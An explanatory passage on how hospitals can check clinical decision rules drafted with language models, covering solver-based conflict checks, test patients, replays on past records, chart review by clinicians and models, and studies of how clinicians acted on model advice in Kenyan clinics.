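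*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives each condition in a rule one of four values: true, false, unknown, or both true and false, for records that contradict themselves. A rule applies only if all its required conditions are true, but it still applies if a reason for not applying it is unknown. This suits the software's purpose of alerting doctors to possible dangers, but it would be wrong for a rule that orders a drug unless the patient is allergic to it.

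### Order, conflicts and unreachable rules

Whether a rule is correct can depend on its position in a list. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assigns lung-cancer patients to one of nine treatment scenarios by going down a list and stopping at the first match. The fifth scenario is for patients whose cancer has spread and whose tumour has no mutation that a targeted drug could treat, but its only condition is that the cancer has spread. This works because the first four entries have already matched the other patients whose cancer has spread. If the fifth entry came first, it would match all of these patients, and the four entries now above it would never be reached.

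In its current position, the fifth entry would also match a patient whose tumour has not been tested for mutations. The system can pass the unknown result to the model that writes the treatment plan, but the patient is still in the scenario for people without a mutation.

The next check is for conflicts with existing rules. Comparing every pair by hand soon becomes impractical, since *n* rules form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 820 for a set of 41. A solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values can satisfy a set of conditions, can do much of this work. If rule A applies under condition *A* and rule B under condition *B*, then:

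- the rules conflict if some patient could satisfy both *A* and *B* and the results are incompatible;
- rule B is redundant if it gives the same result as rule A and no patient could satisfy *B* without satisfying *A*;
- rule B can never apply if no patient could satisfy *B* at all.

Programmers call this kind of proof formal verification. In *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT*, Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos (2019) ran a solver on seven example files from HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data. One rule required the patient to be both 18 or younger and 50 or older. Its writer had probably meant ages 18 to 50 and reversed the comparisons. The solver found the fault in about 0.15 seconds. It would have missed a rule that required an age of 200, because the HL7 format had no way to state the maximum human age.

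Xie and Du corrected the faulty translations in their SGLT2 rules, then used a solver to look for conflicts. They found 37 pairs of rules that gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients, such as to continue or to stop the drug in very severe kidney disease. In another 115 pairs, one rule covered a subset of the other's patients. The remaining 2,442 conflicts affected only patients who had two conditions at once. For example, one rule recommended an SGLT2 inhibitor for kidney disease and another ruled it out for people with symptoms of low blood pressure.

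Many of the 2,442 pairs are probably not mistakes in the guidelines. A doctor treating a patient with both conditions would weigh the two rules against each other, but software needs a written instruction about which one takes precedence. Clinicians still have to decide that for each pair the solver finds.

In a test of 226 pairs, the automated system found 90% of the conflicts, while GPT-5 found 19%. The researchers built the test from their own system's output, which experts then corrected, so the test was less likely to include conflicts that the system had missed. GPT-5 is no longer a current model. A more lasting limitation is that a solver checks only the rules it receives, so if the translation has lost a condition, the proof applies to the wrong rule.

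### A new rule that hides an urgent one

In this invented example, a hospital monitors patients with lung infections at home. The patients report their oxygen saturation (how much oxygen their blood carries) and breathing rate. A nurse reviews the readings that day if the alert level is amber, and phones the patient at once if it is red. The software runs all the rules in order, and each rule that matches replaces the level set by any earlier match.

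| Order | Condition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any patient | Amber |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation below 92% | Red |
| 3 | 25 or more breaths a minute | Red |
| 4 (new) | Patient has COPD and oxygen saturation is 88% to 91% | Amber |

People with COPD, a long-term lung disease, often have low oxygen levels even when they are well, so rule 2 makes nurses phone many of them unnecessarily. A model proposes rule 4, two lung specialists approve it, and a programmer adds it at the end. A clinician then writes down the right level for each of eight test patients.

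| Test | COPD | Oxygen saturation | Breaths a minute | Intended result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 91% | 18 | Red | Red |
| 2 | No | 92% | 18 | Amber | Amber |
| 3 | Yes | 87% | 18 | Red | Red |
| 4 | Yes | 88% | 18 | Amber | Amber |
| 5 | No | 95% | 24 | Amber | Amber |
| 6 | No | 95% | 25 | Red | Red |
| 7 | Yes | 90% | 25 | Red | Amber |
| 8 | Yes | Not recorded | 18 | Ask for a new reading | Amber |

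The first six tests cover both sides of the boundaries between amber and red, and all pass. Test 7 exposes the fault because it is the only one in which the patient matches both rule 3 and rule 4. A patient breathing 25 times a minute needs a call whatever their usual oxygen level, but rule 4 runs last and turns red back to amber. The software reports no error, and the nurse sees an ordinary amber patient. The specialists meant to relax only rule 2, but the code also relaxes rule 3.

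If the most urgent level applied whenever rules conflicted, test 7 would pass but test 4 would fail, because rule 2 would keep that patient red. A better fix is to delete rule 4 and change rule 2 to "below 92%, or below 88% if the patient has COPD". Test 8 will fail until the clinicians add a rule for missing readings.

A solver could have produced the patient in test 7, because it can return an example that satisfies both rule 3 and rule 4. Without a solver, the programmer can run the old and new versions on the same patients and list everyone whose level became less urgent. The clinicians then confirm that they intended each change.

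Hospitals have used similar tests in working record systems. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes an alert built at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center. It reminded emergency nurses to check that a patient with a suspected stroke could swallow before giving medicine by mouth. The team set out the intended behaviour in spreadsheets that clinicians could read, and a program compared them with the alert's actual settings. The comparison showed that the alert would reappear two hours after a nurse had dealt with it, instead of the specified 24.

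All the tests eventually passed, but the alert still missed patients. When the team ran it on live data with the output hidden from nurses, they found that it checked only for scheduled medicines, although emergency doctors often order medicines "as needed". The specification had the same omission as the code, so comparing the two could not reveal it.

Test patients are useful only for checking the rules they trigger. Gupta and colleagues ran their pancreatic-cancer rules on 20 written cases and compared the recommendations with those from a clinician-checked version of the guideline. About 89% of the model's recommendations were correct, and it produced about 77% of those it should have. But the 20 cases triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the scores are little evidence of how the rest would behave. A team should record which rules its tests have triggered and add patients until every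 rule has been triggered.

*Developing public health clinical decision support systems (CDSS) for the outpatient community*, an account of a New York City project, reports that testing took more resources than development. Once a team has written the tests, it can automate much of the work. By 2018, Basit and colleagues could run 6,126 checks on their hospital's system in under three minutes, which makes it practical to repeat them after every change.

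### The COVID-19 triage study

Sivasothy and colleagues (January 2026) compared models' triage rules with those of senior clinicians by testing whole rule sets. The clinicians' set had 41 rules. The study's 109 COVID-19 patients reported symptoms and vital signs three or five times a day for 7 to 18 days, which produced 3,277 assessments. The clinicians' rules marked each assessment red for high risk, green for low risk, "uncertain" if data were missing, or amber by default.

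The researchers first asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for triage rules without naming the variables to use. Even with a sample rule set from financial fraud detection to show the format, only six of 20 attempts used variables comparable to the clinicians'. The rules from those six attempts matched the clinicians' rules on 2% to 26% of assessments.

They then supplied the variables and tried six styles of prompt on eight models, ten times each. The table gives each model's average for its best prompt and the median size of its rule sets across all prompts. Decision points are the words, such as "if", "and" and "or", where the code can branch.

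| Source of the rules | Best average match | Median rules | Median decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 53.2% | 4 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini | 70.7% | 5 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.6% | 7 | 20 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 62.9% | 9 | 19 |
| Grok-4 (reasoning) | 81.7% | 6 | 29 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 70.9% | 27 | 46 |
| Clinicians | The standard | 41 | 44 |

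Across all prompts, the reasoning models' average match with the assessments ranged from 36% to 82%. The lower limit of 32% in the paper's abstract belongs to the ordinary models. Individual rule sets varied far more, from about 1% to 89%. One prompt to Claude 4 Sonnet, repeated ten times, produced rule sets that matched from 2% to 85% of assessments. A hospital that generates and reviews only one rule set could therefore start from a very good or very bad one. Running several versions on the same test patients would at least show where they disagree.

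A rule set's size was a poor guide to its performance. Claude 4 Sonnet's rule sets had about as many decision points as the clinicians' and were typically much longer than Grok-4's. But averaged over all six prompt styles, they matched the clinicians' rules only slightly more often than Grok-4's did (62% against 59%), and Grok-4 did better when each model had its best prompt.

The researchers also read 70 of the rule sets and found two kinds of logical error. Some rules replaced a correct amber with red, which is the same kind of override as in the invented example but errs in the safer direction. Others failed to assign "uncertain" when data were missing. They also report that some models made "uncertain" the default, where the clinicians had chosen amber. They suggest stating the default and defining "uncertain" in the prompt.

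A match rate can hide dangerous errors because it counts every assessment equally. If a hypothetical 2% of assessments were red, a rule set that labelled every red assessment green would lower the match rate by only two percentage points. A hospital should report the match rate separately for each urgency level, starting with the most urgent.

All eight models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But their scores would still only measure agreement with another rule set, because nobody checked which patients became seriously ill.

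### Guidelines in a form that experts can check

Color Health, an American company, had OpenAI's o1 model translate cancer guidelines into first-order logic, a notation for stating exactly which things have which properties. It joins conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and can state that something holds for every patient or for at least one. A rule for a genetic test might read:

for every patient *x*: breast cancer(*x*) and age at diagnosis(*x*) < 65 → recommend gene panel(*x*)

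Experts can see gaps in rules written this way. If one rule on a test covers patients under 65 and the only other rule covers patients over 65, neither applies to someone who is exactly 65. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts review the translated rules and resolve the contradictions, ambiguities and gaps they find. For each patient, a language model then answers the questions the rules depend on, and ordinary software applies the logic.

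The researchers tried the system on 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer, first using their records up to diagnosis and then those up to treatment. A physician changed 260 of the 12,532 answers (2.1%) and 135 of the 2,971 recommended tests (4.5%). These low rates are encouraging, but they cover the whole system and don't measure how accurately o1 translated the guidelines. The physician worked for Color and saw the system's answers before judging them, which would tend to reduce the number of changes.

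Many of the corrections concerned dates. In one case the model gave a 56-year-old's age as over 65, so even a correct rule would give the wrong result. Other corrections addressed problems from the translation. For example, the wording "advanced disease (stage III)" in one question leaves it unclear whether stage IV counts.

The system also lets a hospital rank its own rules above national ones. Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a higher rule may unintentionally override part of a lower one. They suggest limiting each set of rules to a narrow scope, such as one type of cancer, and say that future versions of the system could detect such overrides.

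Newer models can also write the code. In their October 2026 study, Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to help turn guidelines into "rule packs". Each pack contains the conditions to check, the formulas for any calculations, and the path from one decision to the next. The researchers audited the code's structure, tested it on examples from the guidelines and reviewed it by hand. They then froze the packs so that nobody could adjust a rule after seeing the test results.

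In a test on 7,458 cases based on 440 guideline decision trees, small language models extracted the facts and the rule packs made the decisions. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the system's conclusions agreed with the reference 96% of the time, compared with 84% for the best method that left the decisions to the model. On a multiple-choice test, however, the two approaches scored about 70% and 69%.

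The 96% is good evidence that the packs follow the decision trees. But the researchers compiled the rules from the same trees that define the right answers, so a rule that repeated a tree's mistake would count as correct. The scores also cover only the finished packs, so they don't show how many errors the two models made in their drafts or which check caught them. Lu and colleagues state that their checks are not independent clinical validation.

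Their lung-cancer test shows how much a correct rule depends on its input. With structured facts about each patient and a calculated cancer stage, the rules selected the scenario that matched the doctor's plan in 67% of cases. When the researchers gave the same rules a free-text summary and a stage estimated by the model, the figure fell to 25%.

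## Testing approved rules on patient records

Once the code does what the clinicians meant, the hospital can run it on old records to check whether the rule is correct for real patients. A mistake at this stage takes up some of the reviewers' time but doesn't affect anyone's treatment.

### Replaying the rule on past records

The team runs the old rules and the extended rules on the same records, perhaps those of the past two years, and lists only the patients whose result changed. These patients are newly flagged if the extension adds a code or term, and no longer flagged if it adds an exception.

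In this invented example, a hospital's rules for finding people with heart failure flag 1,000 patients, and an extension flags 200 more.

| | Patients flagged | Have heart failure | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Added by the extension | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Extended rules | 1,200 | 980 | 82% |

The extension is wrong about three in five of the patients it adds, but a team that tested only the extended rules would report that a respectable 82% of flagged patients were flagged correctly. The problem would be even harder to see if the old rules flagged more patients. If they had flagged 10,000 and been right about 90% of them, the combined figure would be 89%. A random 100 of the 1,200 flagged patients would include only about 17 of the new ones, so reading more charts wouldn't help much either.

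The team can then sort the 200 patients by which new codes they match. Suppose 105 of them match the same new code and no other, and only five of those 105 have heart failure. Without that code, the extension adds 95 patients, of whom 75 (79%) have the disease.

A replay should use only the information that was in the record when the rule would have run. Hospital staff often enter the final diagnosis codes after a patient has gone home. An alert that depends on those codes could do well in a replay but appear too late to help the patient in actual use.

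Testers can also easily overlook the irrelevant text a new rule matches if they count only the relevant text it finds. In *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System* (Shi and Bucher, 2025), two language models suggested keywords for a program that searches surgical patients' notes for signs of wound infection. The keywords covered 100% of the test snippets (roughly, sentences) that the program's existing rules matched. But a keyword list that matched every snippet would also score 100%, and the researchers did not measure how many irrelevant snippets the new keywords matched. They left that for later because other parts of the program can filter out false matches. The models often suggested words such as "thickening" and "enhancement", which can appear in scan reports unrelated to infection, until the researchers told them to avoid general terms.

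### Reading the charts

A replay shows which patients the extension adds, but someone has to establish whether those patients have the disease, and existing labels may not be good enough for that. In another part of their study, Shi and Bucher asked the models to pick out snippets that could help a reader decide whether a patient had an infection. The models found 98% and 99% of the snippets that human annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only 10% and 8% of the snippets the models picked.

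The researchers then read 100 apparent errors from each of the two models and found only 15 and 24, respectively, plainly irrelevant. Many of the others described symptoms, treatments or risk factors that could help with the diagnosis. The annotators were deciding whether each operation had led to an infection, so they often skipped clues they didn't need. They also missed some strong evidence, such as a patient's return to the operating theatre to have a groin wound washed out.

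To test a new rule, teams usually have clinicians read the charts of a random sample of the newly flagged patients. If the clinicians confirm the disease in 80 of 100, the estimated positive predictive value is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. A team that had decided in advance to require 75% would still not know whether the new rule met its standard. With 320 of 400 confirmed, the interval would narrow to about 76% to 84%. Mixing in some patients whom the new rule didn't flag, and hiding which are which, helps keep reviewers from expecting to find the disease.

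Much smaller samples are common. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) describes a language model that searched the notes of patients with a rare genetic disorder for symptoms and other traits. For each of 17 traits, experts checked three patients the model had marked as having the trait and three it had not. They agreed with the model on all six patients for nine of the traits. Checking six patients is useful as a spot check, but even if all three positive answers for a trait are right, the model's actual positive predictive value for it could be as low as 37%.

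To estimate how many patients the rules miss, the team also needs to review a sample of unflagged patients' charts. Suppose the hospital in the heart-failure example has 100,000 patients, and the extended rules leave 98,800 of them unflagged. Reviewers read 300 of the unflagged patients' charts and find heart failure in three, or 1%. That suggests about 988 missed cases among all the unflagged patients, so the sensitivity is 980/(980 + 988), or about 50%.

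Each sample has to be scaled up to the size of the group it came from before the two are combined. If the team had read 100 flagged charts, found 82 true cases, and pooled them with the three from the unflagged sample without scaling, it would have calculated a sensitivity of 82/85, or 96%. Epidemiologists call this error partial verification bias, and *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) proposes a method to address it.

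Even the correct calculation is very imprecise because it rests on three patients. The 95% interval for the share of missed cases runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. A better plan is to sample most heavily from unflagged patients with some hint of the disease, such as a prescription for a diuretic, and read fewer charts from everyone else. The team then weights each group's results by the group's size.

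### Language models as chart reviewers

Chart review is expensive, typically costing $100 per patient according to Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, tested whether language models could do this review using KEEPER, a system that condenses a patient's coded data into a short summary. For osteoporosis, for example, the summary would show whether the patient had joint pain in the month before the diagnosis, had ever broken a bone, or later received a drug that strengthens bones. An earlier study, *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation*, had found that clinicians did about as well with KEEPER summaries as with full charts, in much less time.

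GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked for a plain yes or no, it recognised 98.5% of true cases but correctly rejected only 3.2% of the others, because it treated almost any recorded diagnosis as proof. Asking it to discuss the evidence and write a clinical narrative raised correct rejections to 19%. Adding a reminder that a single diagnosis is not enough raised them to 83%, while the share of true cases recognised fell to 82%. Adding two worked examples to the final prompt made the results worse. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult patients for this stage, but a team that tried only the first prompt would have accepted nearly every patient as a true case.

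They then compared the models with clinicians on ten diseases. Depending on the model and the test set, sensitivity ranged from 78% to 98% and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the reviewer correctly rejects) from 48% to 98%. Overall, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the individual clinicians. However, the standard for two of the three test sets was a majority vote of clinicians who had read the same summaries, so the models and the clinicians all lacked any information the summaries left out.

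A model can read enough records to measure sensitivity as well as positive predictive value. In one study, GPT-4 judged the records of 25,000 patients chosen at random from everyone in a large insurance database who had any sign of rheumatoid arthritis, including related symptoms, treatments and laboratory tests. This took 92 hours and cost about $900, whereas clinicians would have cost $2.5 million at $100 per patient. GPT-4 classified 360 patients as true cases. Measured against its answers, an established rule for finding rheumatoid arthritis had a positive predictive value of 56.5% (95% confidence interval 52.4% to 60.5%) and a sensitivity of 93.0% (89.9% to 95.5%).

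These intervals account for sampling error but not for GPT-4's mistakes, which could matter a great deal when so few patients have the disease. If GPT-4 had wrongly accepted 0.5% of the people without rheumatoid arthritis, about 120 of the 360 cases it accepted, or a third, would be false. A test on a few dozen patients per disease could not detect an error rate that low.

Mistakes do less damage when the model reads only newly flagged patients, since a larger share of them have the disease. The team can also correct for the mistakes if clinicians have measured the model's accuracy on similar patients. If the model accepts a share *q* of the patients, the true share is approximately

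(*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the best prompt, GPT-4 achieved a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 84%. If a model with the same sensitivity and specificity accepted 40% of the newly flagged patients, the estimated true share would be 34%.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones can probably read full charts more accurately and more cheaply. But a better model would still make mistakes if it were given only the codes the rule uses. For example, if a hospital routinely enters a heart-failure code when it orders a scan to rule the disease out, both the rule and the model reviewing the records could wrongly count those patients as having heart failure. Clinicians should therefore read the full charts of some patients the model accepted and some it rejected.

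### Testing rules that a model wrote

Researchers have begun testing whole phenotypes written by language models against physicians' chart reviews. In *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension*, Aldeia, Herman and La Cava (2025) used records from about 1,200 primary care patients at the University of Pennsylvania. A physician had read each chart and recorded whether the patient had high blood pressure, high blood pressure with unexplained low potassium, or high blood pressure that seemed to resist treatment. The last two can be signs of primary aldosteronism, a treatable hormone disorder that doctors diagnose in fewer than 10% of the people who have it.

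The models, which included GPT-4o, received a description of the condition and a list of the available data, and wrote a short program to identify patients with the condition. In one version of the experiment, the researchers ran the program on training patients and sent the model the program's scores, along with up to ten patients it had wrongly flagged and up to ten it had missed. The model then revised the program, for up to ten rounds. This feedback improved the results. On patients kept out of the training set, GPT-4o's program for treatment-resistant hypertension did about as well as one that members of the same team had built earlier with conventional machine learning. GPT-4o needed at most 200 examples, fewer than machine learning typically requires.

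The study also shows why the choice of standard matters. The researchers scored each program against the physician's chart review and against a simple rule written by experts. For high blood pressure, the expert rule required two or more diagnosis codes, and the detailed prompt gave the model that same definition. A high score against the expert rule therefore meant only that the model had correctly translated the definition into code. The comparison with chart review tested how well the definition itself identified patients with high blood pressure.

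A hospital that uses this method has to keep some patients out of the feedback, because a model that has seen its mistakes can write a rule to fit those particular patients. The feedback contains real patient data, so the model has to run somewhere the hospital can lawfully send it.

*A Rubric-Guided Large Language Model Solution for Opioid Use Disorder Computable Phenotyping* (2026) also uses physicians' chart reviews as the standard, and compares its new method with an ordinary rule based on diagnosis codes. This comparison is worth copying because a new rule may be accurate but no better than the one it replaces. However, a hospital using the new method has to run a language model on every new patient's record to look for 18 kinds of evidence.

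### Hiding a value that the hospital already knows

If a rule fills in a missing laboratory value, the team can test it without reading charts. The team selects patients whose value was measured, hides the measurement, applies the rule and compares the filled-in value with the measured one.

The June 2026 figures from Lotspeich and colleagues imply that 45 of their 1,000 patients had a C-reactive protein result. If the approved list had flagged 61% of them, the same share as among the untested patients, there would have been 27 predictions to check. If 14 of those were correct, the positive predictive value would be 52%, with a confidence interval of 34% to 69%. That interval is too wide to establish whether the list is right more often than wrong, but checking the 27 predictions could have revealed a complete failure.

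Nearly every patient had a blood pressure reading and a body mass index, so the researchers could have used the codes for hypertension and obesity to test the method's underlying assumption that a diagnosis implies an unhealthy measurement. The assumption might have held up poorly for hypertension, since many people with that diagnosis take drugs that keep their blood pressure below 140. The earlier chart review by Lotspeich and colleagues found that 99% of the data matched the source documents, so the measurements seem a reasonable standard for this test.

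A rule that works on tested patients may still fail on untested ones, who are the only people it is for. Among patients with a code for a chest infection, those who looked more ill are more likely to have had a C-reactive protein test and to have had a high result. Timing adds to the difference, because tests are often done in the week of the infection, while the rule would also apply to someone who had the infection a year ago.

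The diagnosis may even come from the test result. A doctor who sees an HbA1c of 8% will record diabetes, so a rule that predicts a high HbA1c from the diabetes code is partly predicting the result from itself. In an untested patient, the code must have come from elsewhere, perhaps an old record or a blood sugar reading at another clinic. All these differences tend to make a rule look better when tested on past records than it will be in use.

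The team can reduce the problem by using results from routine check-ups, where the doctor didn't suspect anything, and by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones in age and medical history. It can't adjust for what the doctor noticed but didn't write down. The team can check the rule directly only by measuring the value in a random sample of the patients for whom the rule filled it in. A hundred results from such patients, if they are already due to give blood and agree to an extra test, would be more informative than any adjustment.

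### Comparing groups and hospitals

An average can also hide large differences between groups of patients. In the heart-failure example, suppose that 60 of the 200 newly flagged patients come from one hospital, where 54 (90%) have the disease, and 140 come from another, where 26 (19%) do. The overall figure is still 40%. The second hospital may be using the code for suspected cases. If so, the extension could be kept for the first hospital and rewritten for the second.

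The team should make the same comparison by sex, age and ethnicity, and look at more than positive predictive value, which depends on how common the condition is in each group. In the study by Aldeia and colleagues, 26% of the Black patients had treatment-resistant hypertension, compared with 11% of the White patients. A rule with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups would have a positive predictive value of 73% among the Black patients and 49% among the White patients. A difference in sensitivity would be more worrying, because the rule would miss a larger share of the sick people in one group. Rules that look for diagnosis codes are prone to this, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer codes.

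Rules are hardest to check in small groups of patients. The same study had 176 patients with treatment-resistant hypertension, but only eight were neither Black nor White. If a rule found all eight, its true sensitivity in that group could still be as low as 69%. The 100 patients in the chart review by Lotspeich and colleagues included five Hispanic patients, one Asian Indian patient and one American Indian or Alaska Native patient. A random sample will usually contain too few people from small groups, so the team has to select extra patients from those groups and weight the results afterwards.

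If the team compares a dozen groups, at least one is likely to look unusual by chance, so it makes sense to read some of the patient charts behind a surprising figure. A real problem usually has a cause that a clinician can recognise, such as a threshold set for men or a clinic that records the condition under a different code.

### Letting the data accept or reject rules

All of these tests use patient records only after clinicians have approved the rules. Some researchers have reversed the order. A language model proposes rules, software tests each one on patient data, and the rules that perform well go into the final set.

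*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a system that produces short checklists in which each item is worth one point. GPT-5 receives summary statistics, but no individual patient's record, and proposes items such as "heart rate divided by mean blood pressure is at least 1.5". Software discards any item that predicts the outcome too weakly or largely duplicates an earlier one, and another call to the model rejects items that make no clinical sense. The model then assembles up to six of the remaining items into a checklist and revises it using the software's measurements of how well each version performs.

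The researchers tried this on eight tasks, such as predicting which patients with heart failure would die in hospital. The data came from a Boston hospital and from intensive care units in 208 US hospitals. The table uses the same measure of prediction that Weavil and colleagues used, on which a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Average over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
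| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| Full system (model's proposals, tested on data) | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk (point scores learned from data, no language model) | 0.68 |
| Optimal Checklists (checklists learned from data, no language model) | 0.62 |
| Language model alone | 0.59 |

The last row is the best evidence for testing proposals on data. Without the software's checks and feedback, the same model wrote checklists that were only slightly better than guessing. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the later rounds of revision, the score was 0.69, so most of the improvement came from the checks. A clinician might have found nothing wrong with the weak checklists, since an item can be medically sensible and still predict death poorly.

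The system also did better than established clinical scores in two tests on patients from elsewhere. In one, a checklist built from British records predicted deaths among Canadians with cystic fibrosis. It scored only about 0.60, so both the checklist and the existing guidelines it outperformed were weak predictors.

The checklists also show that testing on patient data can miss a flawed rule. The heart failure checklist gives one point for a white cell count between 10 and 20 and another for creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0. A patient with a white cell count of 25 and creatinine of 6 gets neither point, and so can score two points lower than a patient with milder results. Three points mean high risk. Few patients have such extreme values, so the upper limits probably made little difference to the checklist's overall performance. The model's own check for clinical sense did not remove these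 limits, but a doctor would probably have questioned them at once.

The checklist for acute kidney injury may partly be recognising injuries that have already happened. One of its items is a high creatinine level, and doctors diagnose the injury from a rise in creatinine. The system could use measurements from as late as ten days after admission. Data alone can't show whether a rule gives a useful warning or repeats what doctors already know. For example, a palliative-care referral would predict death very well, but only because a doctor had already seen that the patient was dying.

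Tests on data can also reject good rules. For a yes-or-no rule, the measure in the table is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, and the system requires each item to reach 0.60. A rule that is never wrong when it applies, but applies to only 10% of the patients who die, scores (0.10 + 1.00)/2, or 0.55, so the system discards it. Many safety rules apply to few patients because they concern a rare drug combination or an uncommon disease. A hospital that wanted such rules would have to judge them by positive predictive value or accept them on clinical grounds.

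In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model also writes rules and revises them after seeing its mistakes. After each revision, the software lists the patients whom the previous version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, and sends the model some examples. This is the replay comparison with the correct answers added, and it shows when a revision that fixes the classifications of ten patients makes those of 20 others wrong. The software keeps every version and selects the one that does best on a separate group of patients, which may not be the latest.

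A plausible first draft of a rule can be badly wrong, as one run on intensive care data shows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max worked from a statistical summary of the data and its own notes on the medical meaning of each variable. Its first rule found about 95% of the patients with the outcome but correctly cleared only about 15% of the rest. Later versions were much better balanced, and the software chose the version from the ninth revision.

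Xu and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines positive predictive value *P* and sensitivity *S* as 2*PS*/(*P* + *S*). Their overall scores are less impressive than they look because half of the patients in their main tests had the condition, so a rule that flagged everyone would score 0.67. After training on ten patients, their method scored slightly higher than this on the intensive care data (0.69) but lower on detecting depression from blood chemistry in UK Biobank, a large health study (0.62). CORELS, an established method that learns rules from data without a language model, scored 0.52 and 0.41 on the same tasks.

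Xu and colleagues compared seven model configurations, using 1,000 training patients. The best F1 for depression was 0.66, from rules written by GPT-5.5 that found 90% of the people with depression but cleared only 19% of those without it. A different method reached 0.67 by flagging everyone, which they rightly called a failure. Depression may be hard to detect from blood chemistry, but a hospital that accepted rules based on F1 alone could end up with one that flags nearly everyone.

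A third test used data from the same Boston hospital to simulate a change in how hospitals assess sepsis. The model had to adapt its old rules to new measurements using only 40 new patients. F1 was 0.02 higher than when the model started from scratch, but accuracy was 59% either way. The adapted rules identified more of the patients with the outcome but also raised more false alarms.

Both systems need a recorded outcome to learn from, which is easier to find for deaths than for diagnoses. If the outcome is a diagnosis code, the hospital can't use the data to detect errors in that code and still has to read charts. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues say that their checklists need expert review and separate tests in different groups of patients before use.

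For most hospitals, the safest approach is to use a rule only if it performs well on patient records and clinicians still approve of it after checking that it doesn't do so for a bad reason. If a rule covers an event so rare that the records contain only a handful of cases, the team has to rely mainly on clinical judgement and should record that it did.

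## How clinician approval fails, and what reduces the failures

Hospitals rely on clinicians to stop bad rules that software checks and checks against old records miss. Few experiments have directly measured how often clinicians approve a bad rule. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which clinicians judged a model's advice about one patient at a time.

In those studies, as in rule review, a clinician reads a confident suggestion and decides whether to accept it. Rule reviewers can usually take longer, look things up and ask a colleague, but they have to imagine the patients, whereas a doctor with a patient has facts that may contradict the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research showing that people defer to a machine more when its answers are harder to check, and a rule's effect on thousands of patients is very hard to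 check by reading. The studies are therefore good evidence that clinicians make these mistakes, but a poor guide to how often a particular hospital's reviewers make them.

### Advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes what clinicians did with a model's advice in routine care. The study covered 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private social enterprise. Most of the staff are clinical officers, non-physicians who can diagnose and prescribe independently. From July to September 2024, clinicians could press a button to send their notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4o, which returned possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. They used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations.

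The researchers sampled these consultations and recruited 30 doctors to compare the notes from before and after the advice. The doctors assessed 1,469 records and judged that 99% of the advice agreed with local guidelines. They found invented or inaccurate material in 50 replies (3.4%). In one, the model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". In 917 consultations (62%), the clinical officer made no changes to the notes in response to the advice.

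| Finding | Consultations |
|---|---|
| The first notes contained a safety risk | 547 |
| The advice removed the risk fully or partly | 118 (67 fully, 51 partly) |
| The clinical officer kept a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 |
| The model gave harmful advice | 115 |
| The harmful advice reached the final notes | 67 (25 fully, 42 partly) |

The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully removed, but the detailed results count 51 of them as only partly removed.

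Clinical officers followed 58% of the harmful advice and, by the researchers' calculation, only 22% of the beneficial advice. The harmful advice may have been easier to follow rather than more persuasive. When the researchers re-examined the cases that the doctors had classed as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinical officer's notes. A clinical officer could follow that advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to follow good advice.

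The counts also depend on who judged. One doctor raised ten of the 37 major concerns. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of a later version of the tool, physicians agreed only weakly on whether an error was present (kappa 0.26). Follow-up reviews in the first study found no patient injured by the harmful advice, but the study had no comparison group of consultations without the model.

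*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on a randomised trial in the same clinics in 2025. Experts reviewed the model's advice in 1,000 cases where it had raised a serious alert. They judged the advice definitely or mostly appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified, and in most of those the officers must have departed from sound advice. Treatment failed in about 2% of patients both with and without the model, and the difference was not significant.

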